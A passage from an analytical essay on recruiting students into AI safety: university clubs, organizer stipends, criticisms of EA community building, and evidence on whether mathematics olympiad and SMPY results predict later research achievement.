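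Students from any university can apply to the Global Challenges Project, which runs three-day residential workshops on AI safety and biosecurity. The project's *October Workshop*, an announcement for a 2025 event in Boston, lists a price of $35, including meals and lodging, with help for people who can't afford to travel. Its *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop* puts typical attendance at 20 to 35. Global Challenges Project (2024) planned six workshops for 2025, in Boston, Oxford and Berkeley. Kairos has since taken over the project and expected to hold six workshops of about 30 people between June and November 2026.

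Students can apply to SPAR, a remote research program that Kairos runs. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* describes three-month projects with a professional mentor, for 5 to 20 hours a week. The spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects and ran from February 16 to May 16, according to SPAR. Mentors review the applications. Kairos received 2,400 applications, apparently for that round, and six months later it received 6,000 for more than 500 places. Kairos says that many applicants mentioned recent events such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, and that the number of strong applications rose more slowly than the total.

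After SPAR, the student could apply to a full-time fellowship such as MATS, whose admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's, according to Transformer. By then the student would have passed four or five rounds of selection, each run by different people, and could have stopped at any of them and lost only time.

### Paying the organizers

Most student clubs rely on volunteers, but from 2022 Open Philanthropy paid many of the students who ran EA and AI safety groups, taking over a program from the Centre for Effective Altruism. In August 2022, Bergal and Zabel explained that better organizers might make a large difference, because many people whose work the foundation valued had credited a student group, and some groups had been much more successful than others, even among top universities.

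In Bergal and Zabel's example, raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth it if that made a group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of typical. For one organizer working 15 hours a week for 30 weeks, the raise would cost $6,750 a year. Twenty such raises would produce one additional very strong group on average, at a cost of $135,000. They were confident this would be a good deal for the foundation, but they weren't sure higher pay would have that effect.

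They also expected some of the complaints that followed, including that high pay could attract people who didn't share the foundation's goals and look frivolous. They wanted organizers to be open-minded and understand their subject, and they considered an ambitious organizer with a weak grasp of it riskier than an unambitious one. By then they had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers they had evaluated directly.

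Open Philanthropy later reported typical pay of $21 to $27 an hour for American undergraduates. At those rates, a student working 10 hours a week through a 15-week semester would have earned $3,150 to $4,050. Open Philanthropy also paid for group expenses, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year. By April 2024, it had recommended about $5.9 million for members of the program.

Open Philanthropy stopped taking new applications for undergraduate stipends at the end of 2024. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, called the decision difficult. In the foundation's surveys, organizers said the stipends had made them more motivated and had increased their hours, and a few couldn't have organized without the money. But they said other students often viewed the payments somewhat negatively, and some organizers were reluctant to mention them. Rose didn't want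 organizers who were already explaining unusual ideas to have to defend their wages too. Food, retreats and other group expenses remained eligible, as did stipends for graduate students.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that if paying organizers was cost-effective, stopping for the sake of appearances wasted money and compromised the principles the clubs were supposed to teach. Another commenter replied that a large part of an organizer's job is attracting people to altruism, so a payment that puts those people off can make the organizer less effective even if it buys more hours of work. A third commenter wanted an exception for students in financial need. Organizing a group helps people get jobs in the field, and students from poorer families are less able to do it for free. This seems the best objection to the change, because need-based stipends could have been smaller and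 easier to defend on campus.

Open Philanthropy handed most of its AI safety groups to Kairos in July 2025, explaining that organizers benefited from more active support than it could provide. Kairos combined the funding with its own mentoring program to create the Pathfinder Fellowship. Each group first receives $500, then money for a budget that the organizers draft with a mentor. Groups without their own legal entity get a card with a spending limit instead of a transfer to an organizer's bank account. Only graduate students can receive a stipend.

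Pathfinder has grown from 15 organizers a semester to 65 in the fall of 2025 and more than 100 in 2026. When Kairos announced its $50 million grant in mid-2026, it was hiring a team to support groups and planned to pay regional organizers who would each help several clubs.

Kairos also funds the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students willing to start new groups. The initiative counts groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. It believes that many capable students have never considered founding one, or are put off by the work and by becoming "the AI safety person" on campus. It asks for introductions to possible founders and offers to do some of the organizing for them. So an outside organization may now prompt a student to start a club, whereas most earlier founders sought out support themselves.

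### Recruiting for numbers

Hawking (2022) argued in *Bad omens in current community building* that EA groups, then growing fast, were driving away some of the people they most needed. Hawking had read about EA for years before university but avoided the local group at first, because its friendliness seemed forced and reminded Hawking of student religious groups. A friend at another university tried an introductory course and criticized some basic arguments in the first session. The organizers thanked him, gave no satisfying reply, and built on the same arguments in later sessions.

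Hawking had also seen organizers read introductory talks from a script and record details of private conversations in a contacts database without asking. One organizer admitted that if there were a series of moves that would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play them.

The main argument was that organizers can count highly engaged members fairly easily, but have a much harder time learning why someone came to one talk and never returned. Hawking imagined two students, Alice and Bob. Alice has met plenty of persuasive people with strange ideas, so she questions the assumptions and waits for good answers. Bob feels aimless, would like someone to tell him what to do, and is convinced almost immediately. An organizer who wants more engaged members by the end of the year will focus on Bob. If Bob then becomes an organizer and recruits people like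 himself, the group will gradually lose the members most likely to notice its mistakes.

This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it was a few friends' experiences. Hawking called the model speculative and could not say with confidence that groups were getting worse at reasoning. A Cambridge organizer added that helpers at a freshers' fair stall had overheard about ten groups of three students describing EA as a cult. That was 1 to 1.5 percent of the roughly 2,000 to 3,000 people who passed by, though others may have thought the same without saying so. Another commenter saw no reason to change useful methods because of a few teenagers' remarks and wanted to hear instead from capable people who had thought hard about EA and decided not to join.

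A commenter who had talked to organizers at several leading American universities thought Hawking had misjudged their goals. According to the commenter, those organizers mostly hoped members would do good research, take useful jobs or start ambitious projects, and cared less about whether they identified with EA. These goals are better, but the problem remains, because organizers can count jobs almost as easily as engaged members, and neither count includes a student who leaves after raising a good objection.

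### A resignation at Columbia

Hawking's essay was among the criticisms that changed Dave Banerjee's mind. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), Banerjee explained why he had resigned as president of Columbia's EA group and left the movement. He had joined through an introductory course in his first year. Three months later, he took a free trip to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat. He had about thirty one-to-one meetings at the conference, and almost everyone at the retreat told him that AI safety was the most important problem. He knew too little to argue and went home agreeing with them.

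After several months, he concluded that he had been "duped". He still thought AI safety might be the most important problem, but he had adopted the view because confident people held it. People in EA had welcomed the view without asking for his reasons, but expected him to explain himself once he became doubtful.

As president, Banerjee had treated others similarly. At the end of one course, he asked five participants to name the world's most pressing problem. Two said AI safety, though neither had a background in AI. He encouraged those two to apply for conferences, advanced courses and Global Challenges Project workshops, and didn't follow up with the other three. He also ran a retreat for newcomers and felt he had failed because none of them came away taking EA seriously.

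Banerjee thought the order of the course contributed to this. It covered effective charities and animals first, then existential risk and AI. Students who liked only the early weeks could conclude that EA had no place for them, while those who liked the later weeks stayed and ran the next course. A group could therefore come to agree about AI even if the course never changed anyone's mind. Banerjee acknowledged that he probably overestimated the facilitators' influence, and that most people who became deeply involved already had compatible views.

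His objection to retreats was partly practical. A participant hears unfamiliar arguments for several days, with no free evening to look up counterarguments. Anyone who disagrees has to do so in front of strangers they hope will like them. By the time they can read the other side at home, they already have a strong impression to overcome.

Banerjee also said he had been paid an "outrageous" amount. He didn't think the money made him take the job more seriously, and he suspected the same of other organizers, many of whom came from wealthy families. He suggested paying only students who needed the money, or cutting pay to about $15 an hour. A commenter added that organizers who expect more money for promoting AI safety may gradually come to believe in it more, because it is uncomfortable to promote something you doubt.

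One reader, a former organizer, described an almost identical experience at another university and felt certain that falsely claiming to prioritize AI safety would bring in funding. Another, who had worked at CFAR, said its workshops had deliberately used an intense atmosphere to make people more open to changing their minds, but only to teach ways of thinking. This reader was disturbed to hear that similar settings were being used to promote a particular cause.

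Others thought Banerjee had generalized too far. An organizer at the University of Waterloo in Canada said the group there had no introductory course or paid organizers and just helped students with projects. Another reader asked whether people also need a background in climate science before they can prioritize climate change. That seems fair, since few undergraduates are experts on any major problem. Another commenter proposed a more useful test, which is whether students can explain their reasons in their own words. Two students out of five is very weak evidence of conformity, because a sample that small is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent.

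Jessica McCurdy, who led the Centre for Effective Altruism's work with university groups, gave the official reply. She shared the worry about poor reasoning and said that one of the most common reasons for refusing to support a group was that its organizers agreed with EA ideas without understanding the arguments. Her team tested organizers' understanding in interviews by presenting counterarguments. She defended retreats as a rare chance to think about big questions and meet people who had acted on their answers, though she wanted participants to have other communities to go back to. Her own first retreats had been intense and often made her feel she didn't belong, but she was glad she went.

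Will MacAskill, one of EA's founders, said he had also felt pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He thought local groups were especially vulnerable because they could count new AI safety researchers more easily than people who had carefully formed their own views. His main suggestion was a separate movement for AI safety. Some commenters welcomed the idea, but one feared it would make each movement less intellectually diverse.

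### AI safety groups in 2026

MacAskill's suggestion has largely come true on campus. Columbia, for example, has a separate AI safety club, and CAIAC's *Technical Fellowship* describes its eight-week reading group. Students who join the group know from the start that it is about AI, so Banerjee's complaint that the EA course begins with charity and turns to AI in later weeks doesn't apply to these clubs. Most of his complaint about pay doesn't apply either, because Pathfinder gives undergraduates no stipend.

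Separating AI safety clubs from EA groups has a drawback, though. An EA group that worked well would include people who thought malaria or factory farming mattered more than AI and could explain why. A club whose members all joined because of AI has fewer such people. Its members can still defer to one another about how soon dangerous AI will arrive, how likely a catastrophe is, or whether it is wise to work for an AI company. AISST does not list the case that the danger is exaggerated among its advertised topics, although individual readings may make that case.

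The people students meet at workshops may not correct this. Transformer has described AI safety as a small field where funders and researchers often live and work close together, and where groupthink can be mistaken for truth. It also quotes other researchers who warn that people worried about AI may read too much into evidence of AI systems behaving badly. These are criticisms of professionals, but professionals write many of the readings and attend many of the workshops.

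Hawking's worry about numbers still seems relevant. Georgia Tech's organizers open their account of 2025–26 with the number of members they placed in AI safety roles. They plan to spend less of the course on technical papers and more on strategy and the case for AI safety, and they want speakers to do the same. Their reason, that audiences couldn't follow narrow technical talks, is sensible, but the change moves the club away from Harvard and MIT's approach in 2022, which relied mostly on interesting problems to attract people.

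The organizers also advise keeping food and events on time, avoiding typos and ending every meeting with something for members to do next. Other student clubs might give the same advice, and careers offices also encourage students to attend workshops and apply for fellowships. Encouragement becomes pressure when a student has to agree in order to keep friends or opportunities. Georgia Tech's account doesn't describe anything like that, but it comes from the organizers, and members who felt such pressure might not have told them.

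Workshops have changed less than any other part of the old system. Banerjee had steered students toward the Global Challenges Project in particular, and Kairos is expanding the project because it considers short residential workshops the best way it knows to get people already familiar with AI safety to "finally make the pivot into full-time work". Banerjee feared retreats for much the same reason. Most of these participants have heard the arguments before, which makes them less vulnerable than he was, and the workshops last three days rather than the five he described. But Banerjee took several months to notice that he had deferred to other people, so a survey six months after a workshop would be much more informative than one on the last day.

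Money can still influence organizers without stipends. Pathfinder offers them career advice from mentors who have worked at leading AI safety organizations. A student who hopes to work at one of those organizations has a reason not to seem too doubtful about the field, and a job there is worth more than $27 an hour. Any club connected to a profession has some version of this problem, but it is worse in AI safety because Coefficient Giving funds so much of the field.

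It is less clear whether anyone checks organizers' reasoning as McCurdy's team did. According to Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*, the application takes about an hour and includes written answers and two short recordings, and most decisions are made without a call. Good written questions can reveal whether someone understands the arguments against their view, but an interviewer can follow up on a weak answer. That matters more as the number of groups grows, because a new club may have only one or two people who know the subject.

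Kairos has dealt more directly with one of Hawking's complaints. It is piloting a database called Talent Commons, in which organizations share information about program participants and job applicants. Kairos describes it as "consent-first" and says people will be able to see everything in their profiles and opt out at any time. That is a clear improvement on recording conversations without asking. But if most employers come to use the database, as Kairos hopes, opting out could hurt someone's job prospects, and employers could see a student organizer's remarks about an applicant.

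Critics still make similar complaints about EA. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* argues that social dynamics increasingly explain why people in the movement agree with one another. There is much less evidence about AI safety clubs. The published figures come from organizers and cover applicants, attendance and jobs, but not whether members felt free to disagree. The best people to ask would be those who left. Georgia Tech's 2025–26 attendance rates imply that about 70 people dropped out of the two courses. Hawking suggested offering people who leave pizza in exchange for honest feedback about why they left.

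## Does mathematical talent at school predict research achievement later?

University clubs leave most of the selecting to admissions offices, but camps have to judge ability in teenagers who have never done research. SPARC began with students who had top national rankings in mathematics competitions. Selecting students this way makes sense only if competition results predict achievement decades later.

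Economists have found that medalists at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) win major science prizes far more often than graduates of the world's leading universities. Psychologists and sports scientists have found that a field's top young performers and its top adult performers are mostly different people. Both findings can be true because the studies measure different things.

### Hit rate and coverage

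A hit rate is the share of selected young people who later achieve the outcome of interest. Coverage is the share of all later achievers who had been selected when young.

In a hypothetical country, a contest picks 100 of the 100,000 students in one school year. Thirty years later, 200 of the 100,000 are leading researchers, including 10 of the contest's picks. The contest's hit rate is 10 out of 100, or 10 percent, and its coverage is 10 out of 200, or 5 percent.

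The contest was informative even though it missed 95 percent of the leading researchers. Of the 100 students it picked, 10 became leading researchers, compared with only 190 of the 99,900 it passed over, or about 0.2 percent. The students it picked were therefore about 50 times as likely to become leading researchers as the others. It missed most of the leading researchers mainly because it picked so few students. Even if all 100 had succeeded, they would have made up only half of the 200.

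The hit rate, meaning the share of mathematically talented students who later become strong researchers, matters most to a camp that spends thousands of dollars on each student. A funder who wonders whether camps could supply most of a field's best people has more use for coverage, the share of strong researchers who showed such talent at school.

### Olympiad contestants as adults

It isn't obvious that IMO performance should predict research achievement. The six problems all have known solutions, and contestants work alone for four and a half hours on each of two days. A research mathematician has to choose a question and may spend years on it before learning that it has no good answer.

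*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced all 4,710 people who competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000, using records of mathematics doctorates and publications up to 2015. After adjusting for each contestant's country and year, each extra point out of 42 was associated with a 1-percentage-point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6 percent more mathematics publications and 4.3 percent more citations. A ten-point difference, slightly less than one standard deviation, corresponds to roughly 30 percent more publications and 50 percent more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement more strongly than points on the easy ones.

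These percentages include people who left mathematics and published nothing, so they partly reflect who stayed in the field. Most contestants left. About 22 percent earned a doctorate in mathematics, and even among gold medalists the share works out to only about 40 percent.

The gap was widest for the rarest achievements. A gold medalist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten top-ranked mathematics departments. That ratio is based on very few people, since only about nine of the 4,710 contestants had won a Fields Medal. But Agarwal and Gaule found the same pattern, though weaker, in publications, citations and invitations to speak at the field's main congress.

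In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) extended the work to five olympiads (mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics and biology) and to prizes across the sciences. They checked which winners of 126 awards between 2010 and 2023, including the Nobel Prizes, had competed in an olympiad. About one IMO gold medalist in 56 had won at least one of the awards, compared with about one in 4,150 undergraduates at ten leading universities, including Harvard, MIT and Cambridge. Gold medalists were therefore about 70 times as likely as these undergraduates to have won an award, silver medalists 24 times as likely, and bronze medalists 9 times as likely.

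The comparison slightly favors the olympiads because it includes contestants only up to 2003 but university students who enrolled as late as 2009, the youngest of whom had barely reached their thirties by 2023. If the universities admitted similar numbers each year, leaving out the later students would raise the universities' rate by a quarter at most. That would cut the multiple for gold medalists from 70 to about 56, which is still large.

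Less exceptional achievements were much more common. Agarwal and colleagues looked up the top 100 scorers in each of the five olympiads held in 2000 and found that 58 percent had earned a doctorate in some subject, compared with about 1 percent of Americans. The exact figure could easily be different for another year's contestants.

### Why the subject of the contest matters

Some olympiads predicted prizes better than others. IMO contestants won 82 percent of the prizes that went to olympiad participants. Informatics contestants won 10 prizes, physics contestants 9, chemistry contestants 1, and biology contestants none.

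Among the chemistry olympiad's top scorers, 66 percent earned doctorates, about the same as in mathematics, so a lack of interest in research doesn't explain the chemists' record. Youth doesn't explain it either, because the chemistry olympiad began in 1968, about two decades before the informatics olympiad, and its early contestants have had plenty of time to win prizes. The biology olympiad started in 1990, so age may be part of the explanation there.

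Agarwal and colleagues consider three explanations. Research outside mathematics may depend more on equipment and luck. But IMO contestants also won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than either the physics or the informatics contestants won in all fields combined. Mathematics problems may also be a better test of whatever ability research requires. Or IMO medalists may be more exceptional because they come from a larger pool, since anyone with paper and a pencil can practice. The data can't separate the last two explanations.

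No olympiad covers AI safety. The IMO's record is more likely to carry over to it if mathematics problems detect a general ability than if each contest mostly selects people suited to its own subject. The 11 prizes outside mathematics are modest evidence for a general ability, though mathematicians also work on problems in physics and computer science, where their training is useful.

An expensive program benefits greatly from selecting students who are likely to succeed later. Suppose a camp costs $5,000 per student, the top of SPARC's range, and wants to reach future winners of major science prizes. If it filled every place with IMO gold medalists, it would spend about $280,000 for each future winner it taught. With typical students from the ten universities, it would spend about $21 million. No camp achieves the first figure, since only three students in one of SPARC's classes of about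 thirty had been to the IMO. Both figures are the cost of teaching a future winner, who might well have won without the camp.

### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

Few teenagers reach the IMO, and most camps also admit students with weaker records. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), now based at Vanderbilt University, covers a wider range of ability. It began in 1971 and has followed more than 5,000 people in five groups, according to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*. SMPY found four of the groups by giving the SAT, a college admissions test, to 12- and 13-year-olds. The SAT was written for students about to leave high school, so it was hard enough to distinguish the top 1 percent of these younger children from the top 0.01 percent. Children at both levels get nearly everything right on tests meant for their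 own age.

*Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) reports on 1,650 people whom SMPY had placed in the top 1 percent for mathematical reasoning at 13. About four decades later, 4.1 percent of them had tenure at a major research university and 2.3 percent were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. Together they had published 7,572 refereed articles and received 681 patents. These rates are far higher than in the general population, but the vast majority of the group did not get tenure at a major research university.

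Even within the top 1 percent, higher scores predicted more achievement later. In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided more than 2,300 participants into quarters by their SAT scores at age 13. More than 25 years later, the top quarter were clearly more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a scientific publication, a patent or a very high income. Lubinski and Benbow, who direct SMPY, conclude that there is no threshold beyond which more ability stops helping. The rate of prizes among IMO medalists also rises from bronze to gold, which suggests the same thing.

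The most extreme SMPY group scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning before age 13. SMPY researchers surveyed the group again in 2017 and 2018, when its members were about 50, along with 525 people first contacted as doctoral students in leading American science and engineering departments. About 11 percent of the precocious children had tenure at a research-intensive university, compared with about 14 percent of the former doctoral students. A test at 12 thus predicted tenure nearly as well as admission to a top graduate program, which is based on many more years of evidence.

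The test was much worse at predicting scientific research. About three-quarters of the former doctoral students had published in a STEM field, compared with about a quarter of the precocious children. Many of the other children had succeeded in law, medicine, business or the humanities. Recruiters who want capable people of any kind could do well to look at 12-year-olds, but those who want technical researchers can find them at a far higher rate by waiting until people have chosen a field.

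Test scores at 13 partly predict the kind of work people later publish or patent. Lubinski and Benbow describe 563 participants who also took tests of spatial ability, such as imagining how objects look when rotated. By age 48, 160 of them had published refereed work or secured a patent. Their mathematical and verbal scores at 13 accounted for 10.5 percent of the variation in the kind of work they produced, and adding the spatial scores raised this to 18 percent. People with relatively strong verbal scores leaned toward the humanities and social sciences. So a contest in mathematics alone may be a poor way to find people who will be good at AI policy, even if it finds good mathematicians.

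SMPY's figures show how many of the gifted children it followed later became, for example, professors or inventors, but not what share of all professors or inventors were gifted as children, because the study doesn't follow everyone else. Benbow and Lubinski (2026) announced in *Study Updates* that the next survey of the people SMPY identified in the 1970s will begin in January 2027.

### The case that early and later stars are different people

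The main evidence on the other side is a review in *Science* by Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*. They combined 19 datasets with 34,839 top adult performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, chess players and composers. In sports, chess and education, they found that exceptional young performers and exceptional adults were nearly 90 percent different people.

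The "nearly 90 percent different" figure combines the hit rate and coverage. In athletics, 18 percent of junior internationals went on to compete internationally as adults, and 28 percent of adult internationals had competed internationally as juniors. For every 100 junior internationals, then, the 18 who succeed later make up 28 percent of the adult group, which must have about 64 people. The two groups together contain 100 + 64 − 18 = 146 different people. Of these, 18, or 12 percent, belong to both groups, and the other 88 percent belong to only one.

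A selection method can work well even when such a figure makes it look bad. In the imagined country, 10 of the contest's 100 picks are among the 200 leading researchers. The two groups contain 290 people in total, and 97 percent of them are in only one group, yet the picks were about 50 times as likely to succeed.

The figure also depends heavily on the sizes of the two groups. Güllich and colleagues report that the top 1 percent of children on cognitive tests and the top 5 percent of earners in their mid-thirties are 99 percent different people. Because the second group is five times as large as the first, the two would still have been 80 percent different if every one of those children had become a top earner. In chess, the review compares 77 players who had ranked in the world's top ten for their age with 26 who later ranked in the adult top ten, so at least 51 of the young players could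 not have been in the adult group.

Alex Dimakis, in a post quoted on the website Bubbles, called this part of the argument a base-rate fallacy, because far more children are outside the elite than in it. The review acknowledges this imbalance and estimates that athletes who reached an international junior championship were 49 times as likely as other young athletes to reach a senior one. Most senior internationals still had not reached a junior championship, because more than 99 percent of young athletes never do.

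None of the review's datasets follow mathematics contestants, so it offers little direct evidence about contests. Its comparison of Nobel laureates with other nominees starts 28 years before the prize or nomination, when most of them were already working scientists. Researchers also did not trace the childhoods of all 34,839 people in the review. One of the studies covers more than 26,000 scientists, film directors and artists, and it examines what they worked on around their most successful years as adults.

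### How studying only the best can mislead

Güllich and colleagues also claim that, among the very best adults, the most successful had performed worse when young than those just below them. Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had less impressive early citation records than nominees who never won. World-class athletes had lagged behind athletes who would peak at national level. At 14, chess players who later reached the world's top three were rated 62 points below those who would peak between fourth and tenth. If this pattern reflected how talent develops, a camp that took the strongest 15-year-olds might be choosing the wrong students.

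But a negative relationship can also appear because of how people were selected for the comparison. Suppose there are 16 scientists, one for each combination of an early-work score from 1 to 4 and a later-work score from 1 to 4. Across all 16, the two scores are unrelated. A committee nominates everyone whose scores add up to at least 6, then gives a prize to each nominee with a later-work score of 4.

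| Early score | Later score | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | Wins |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | Wins |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | Wins |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | Nominated only |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | Nominated only |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | Nominated only |

The winners' early scores average 3 and the losing nominees' average 3.7, even though a better start never reduced a scientist's chance of winning. None of the four scientists with an early score of 1 won, while one in four did at every other level. This pattern, called Berkson's paradox, appears because a weak starter has to do outstanding later work to be nominated at all, whereas a strong starter can be nominated for less impressive work.

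Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's Danish blog post *Selektions bias* (2025), makes this criticism of the review. He argues that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the whole population, but that looking only at the elite reverses the correlation, which makes the negative slope "the mechanical consequence of selection". A preprint, *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, reaches a similar conclusion using simulations and data from chess and athletics. It finds that the size of the effect depends strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

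Güllich and colleagues had already considered whether the small differences among top performers, or the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones, could explain their results, and concluded that neither would account for a negative relationship. That is a reasonable answer to those two objections, but Berkson's paradox can produce a negative relationship, as the 16 scientists show.

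The critics' explanation has limits too. If researchers choose a sample only by adult performance, and early and adult performance follow the usual bell curves, the relationship between them weakens but doesn't reverse. It reverses in the example because early work helps people get nominated but doesn't count toward the final prize. This could well be true of Nobel nominees, whose reputations depend on a whole career. Something similar could happen in sports if junior champions get funding and coaching that keep them competing, while late developers quit unless they become very good. It is harder to see how it would happen in chess, where players qualify by their ratings, but that comparison involves only 24 players. The review hasn't shown that the negative relationship is real in any field, though it may be in some.

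Even if the negative relationship among Nobel nominees is real, it would be of little use to a camp, whose applicants are a much more varied group. The review nonetheless advises elite programs to look for young people who perform above average but not at the top. But in mathematics, gold medalists later achieve more than silver medalists, who achieve more than bronze medalists, and SMPY's top quarter achieves more than its bottom quarter. Both comparisons follow people from youth, so they aren't limited to adults who succeeded.

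The review's warning about incentives is more persuasive. If a program admits students for early results in one subject, parents and teachers have a reason to push children into that subject sooner and drop everything else. A free camp probably isn't a big enough prize to cause this by itself, but the $50,000 that Atlas once offered might have been. Atlas listed olympiad medals among the signs of ability it looked for.

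### Putting the two together

People who had competed in an international olympiad won only 107 of the 2,124 prizes that Agarwal and colleagues counted, or about 5 percent. But the same study found that IMO gold medalists win such prizes at 70 times the rate of students from leading universities, so a gold medal is a very strong predictor of winning one.

| Selected group | Later achievement | Hit rate | Coverage |
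|---|---|---|---|
| IMO gold medalists | A major science prize | 1.8 percent | Under 5 percent |
| Top scorers in five olympiads in 2000 | A doctorate | 58 percent | Far below 1 percent |
| Top 1 percent in mathematics at 13 | Tenure at a major research university | 4.1 percent | Not measured |
| Junior international athletes | Competing internationally as adults | 18 percent | 28 percent |

IMO contestants won 12.6 percent of the mathematics prizes. The published shares imply that there were about 600 of these prizes and 1,500 in other fields, and that contestants won at most about 30 of the 1,500, or 2 percent. The lower figure may be a better guide for a field like AI safety, which draws on computer science, philosophy and policy as well as mathematics.

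These figures probably understate the olympiads' reach today. About 345 students competed across all the international olympiads in 1985, compared with about 1,800 in 2022, and many recent prizewinners left school well before the expansion. The Fields Medal is a useful check because it goes only to mathematicians under 40. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026) reports that two of that year's four winners, Yu Deng and Jacob Tsimerman, had won IMO gold medals. The other two, John Pardon and Hong Wang, are not on its list of former contestants.

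Two out of four is a coverage of 50 percent, four times the figure for mathematics prizes in general. But with only four winners, the result is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent. The age limit also favors people who succeed early, and a school contest detects early success. The result fits the view that the IMO finds a large minority of the best young mathematicians, but it doesn't establish how large that minority is.

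Even so, few IMO gold medalists go on to win a Fields Medal. About 50 students win gold each year, or about 200 in the four years between Fields Medal ceremonies. If gold medalists won all four Fields Medals every time, only about 2 percent of them would ever win one. The same limit applies to any prize this rare, so a camp shouldn't expect many of its students to reach the very top, however well it chooses them.

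### Whether the evidence carries over to AI safety

No study has measured whether contest results predict success in AI safety research or policy. Some examples are encouraging, such as SPARC's co-founders Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who both competed in international olympiads before they became safety researchers. But people remember them because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the olympiad contestants who tried AI safety and accomplished little.

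Mathematically talented people can also go on to build the AI systems that worry people in AI safety. Agarwal and colleagues name Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman as former olympiad participants on OpenAI's founding team. Schulman also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and taught at SPARC. A contest score may help predict how much someone will achieve, but it doesn't predict whether they will work on making AI safer or more capable.

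Open Philanthropy could easily have got a partial answer by asking the 217 people in its 2020 survey how they had done in school competitions. Their answers would have given a rough estimate of coverage, though only among people the foundation's advisers already thought promising. Estimating the hit rate would be harder, because it would require tracing a full set of contestants, including those who never considered AI safety.

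Prediction also doesn't show that contests or camps *cause* later success. Training for an olympiad might make a student a better problem-solver, and a medal might help them get into a good university. Or both the medal and the later research might come from abilities the student already had. Agarwal and colleagues report that, in an earlier study by Agarwal and Gaule, contestants who just made the cutoff for a higher IMO medal were no more likely to earn a doctorate than those who just missed it. This suggests that the award itself has little effect at this level, but both groups had trained, so the comparison can't show whether the training helped. Agarwal and colleagues say there is even less evidence about the effect of training.

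For camps, whether attending improves students' later achievement matters more than whether talent predicts it. The students most likely to succeed in research are also the most likely to succeed without help. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that enough advanced education raises gifted students' chances of exceptional careers, but the students who seek out more of it may also be the most ambitious. Cohodes and colleagues avoided this problem by studying camps that admitted students by lottery, and found that the camps led to more STEM degrees. However, those students probably had more to gain than an IMO medalist would.

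All of these hit rates come from careers in which people did the mathematics themselves. The contestants Agarwal and Gaule traced competed between 1981 and 2000, and the later study covers prizes only up to 2023. AI systems now prove major theorems, and they are especially good at solving clearly stated problems with definite answers, which is what the IMO tests. The work left for people may be more about deciding which problems matter and whether to trust the results. Contest scores could still predict who does that well if they mainly reflect general ability, as the varied careers of SMPY's participants suggest they might, but they will be much less useful than before if they mainly reflect a trained skill.

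*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. The survey measured how people saw their own prospects, and those most worried about AI may have been most likely to answer, so it doesn't show that mathematical ability has lost its value.

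One reason for searching for mathematicians at 15 is weaker if many people with proven research ability are thinking of leaving mathematics, because AI safety organizations could try to recruit them now. An organization hiring a postdoctoral researcher can read that person's papers, which are better evidence of research ability than a school contest score, and the researcher could start work within months.

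## Whom does a search through mathematics competitions miss?

People who had competed in an international olympiad won only about 5 percent of the science prizes that Agarwal and colleagues counted. Some of the other winners would have done badly in any contest, or wouldn't have enjoyed one. Others may have had the ability but no contest at their school, no coach, or no place left on the national team. Students who did reach the IMO might have lacked the money or the visa to study where they wanted. Many teenagers who would do well at a camp like SPARC have probably never heard of it.

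### Who enters a contest

In the United States, the search begins with the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), a set of 25-question multiple-choice tests. The best scorers take a harder exam, the top 500 on that exam enter the national olympiad, and further tests and training camps produce a team of six for the IMO. In 2007, about 225,000 students at some 3,000 high schools took the AMC, or roughly one in 70 American high schoolers.

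The AMC reaches more of the best students than this suggests, because strong schools are more likely to offer it. But *Dynamics of the Gender Gap in High Math Achievement* (Ellison and Swanson, 2023) estimates that only about 20 percent of students at participating schools with a perfect math SAT score take it. By contrast, at least 80 percent of the top performers in several other mathematics contests also took the AMC. So a recruiter working from AMC results would find most of the students who like contests, but could miss most of those who excel at school mathematics but have other interests.

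Ellison and Swanson think this matters less at the highest scores, which take years of practice to reach. They compare students with those scores to teenagers who can throw a curveball and a 90-mile-an-hour fastball, nearly all of whom already play competitive baseball. The comparison is convincing for students who already have the skills, but it leaves out children who would have become just as good if someone had started training them at 12.

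Brazil's contest for public schools, OBMEP, reaches far more children. Agarwal and colleagues report that about 18 million students take part, or 90 percent of the school-age population. A child doesn't need an ambitious parent or an unusually keen teacher to first try hard problems. Agarwal and colleagues use the figure to show how much national contests vary, and don't examine whether Brazil finds more future scientists as a result. Promising children identified by a test in a remote town still need someone to teach them afterward.

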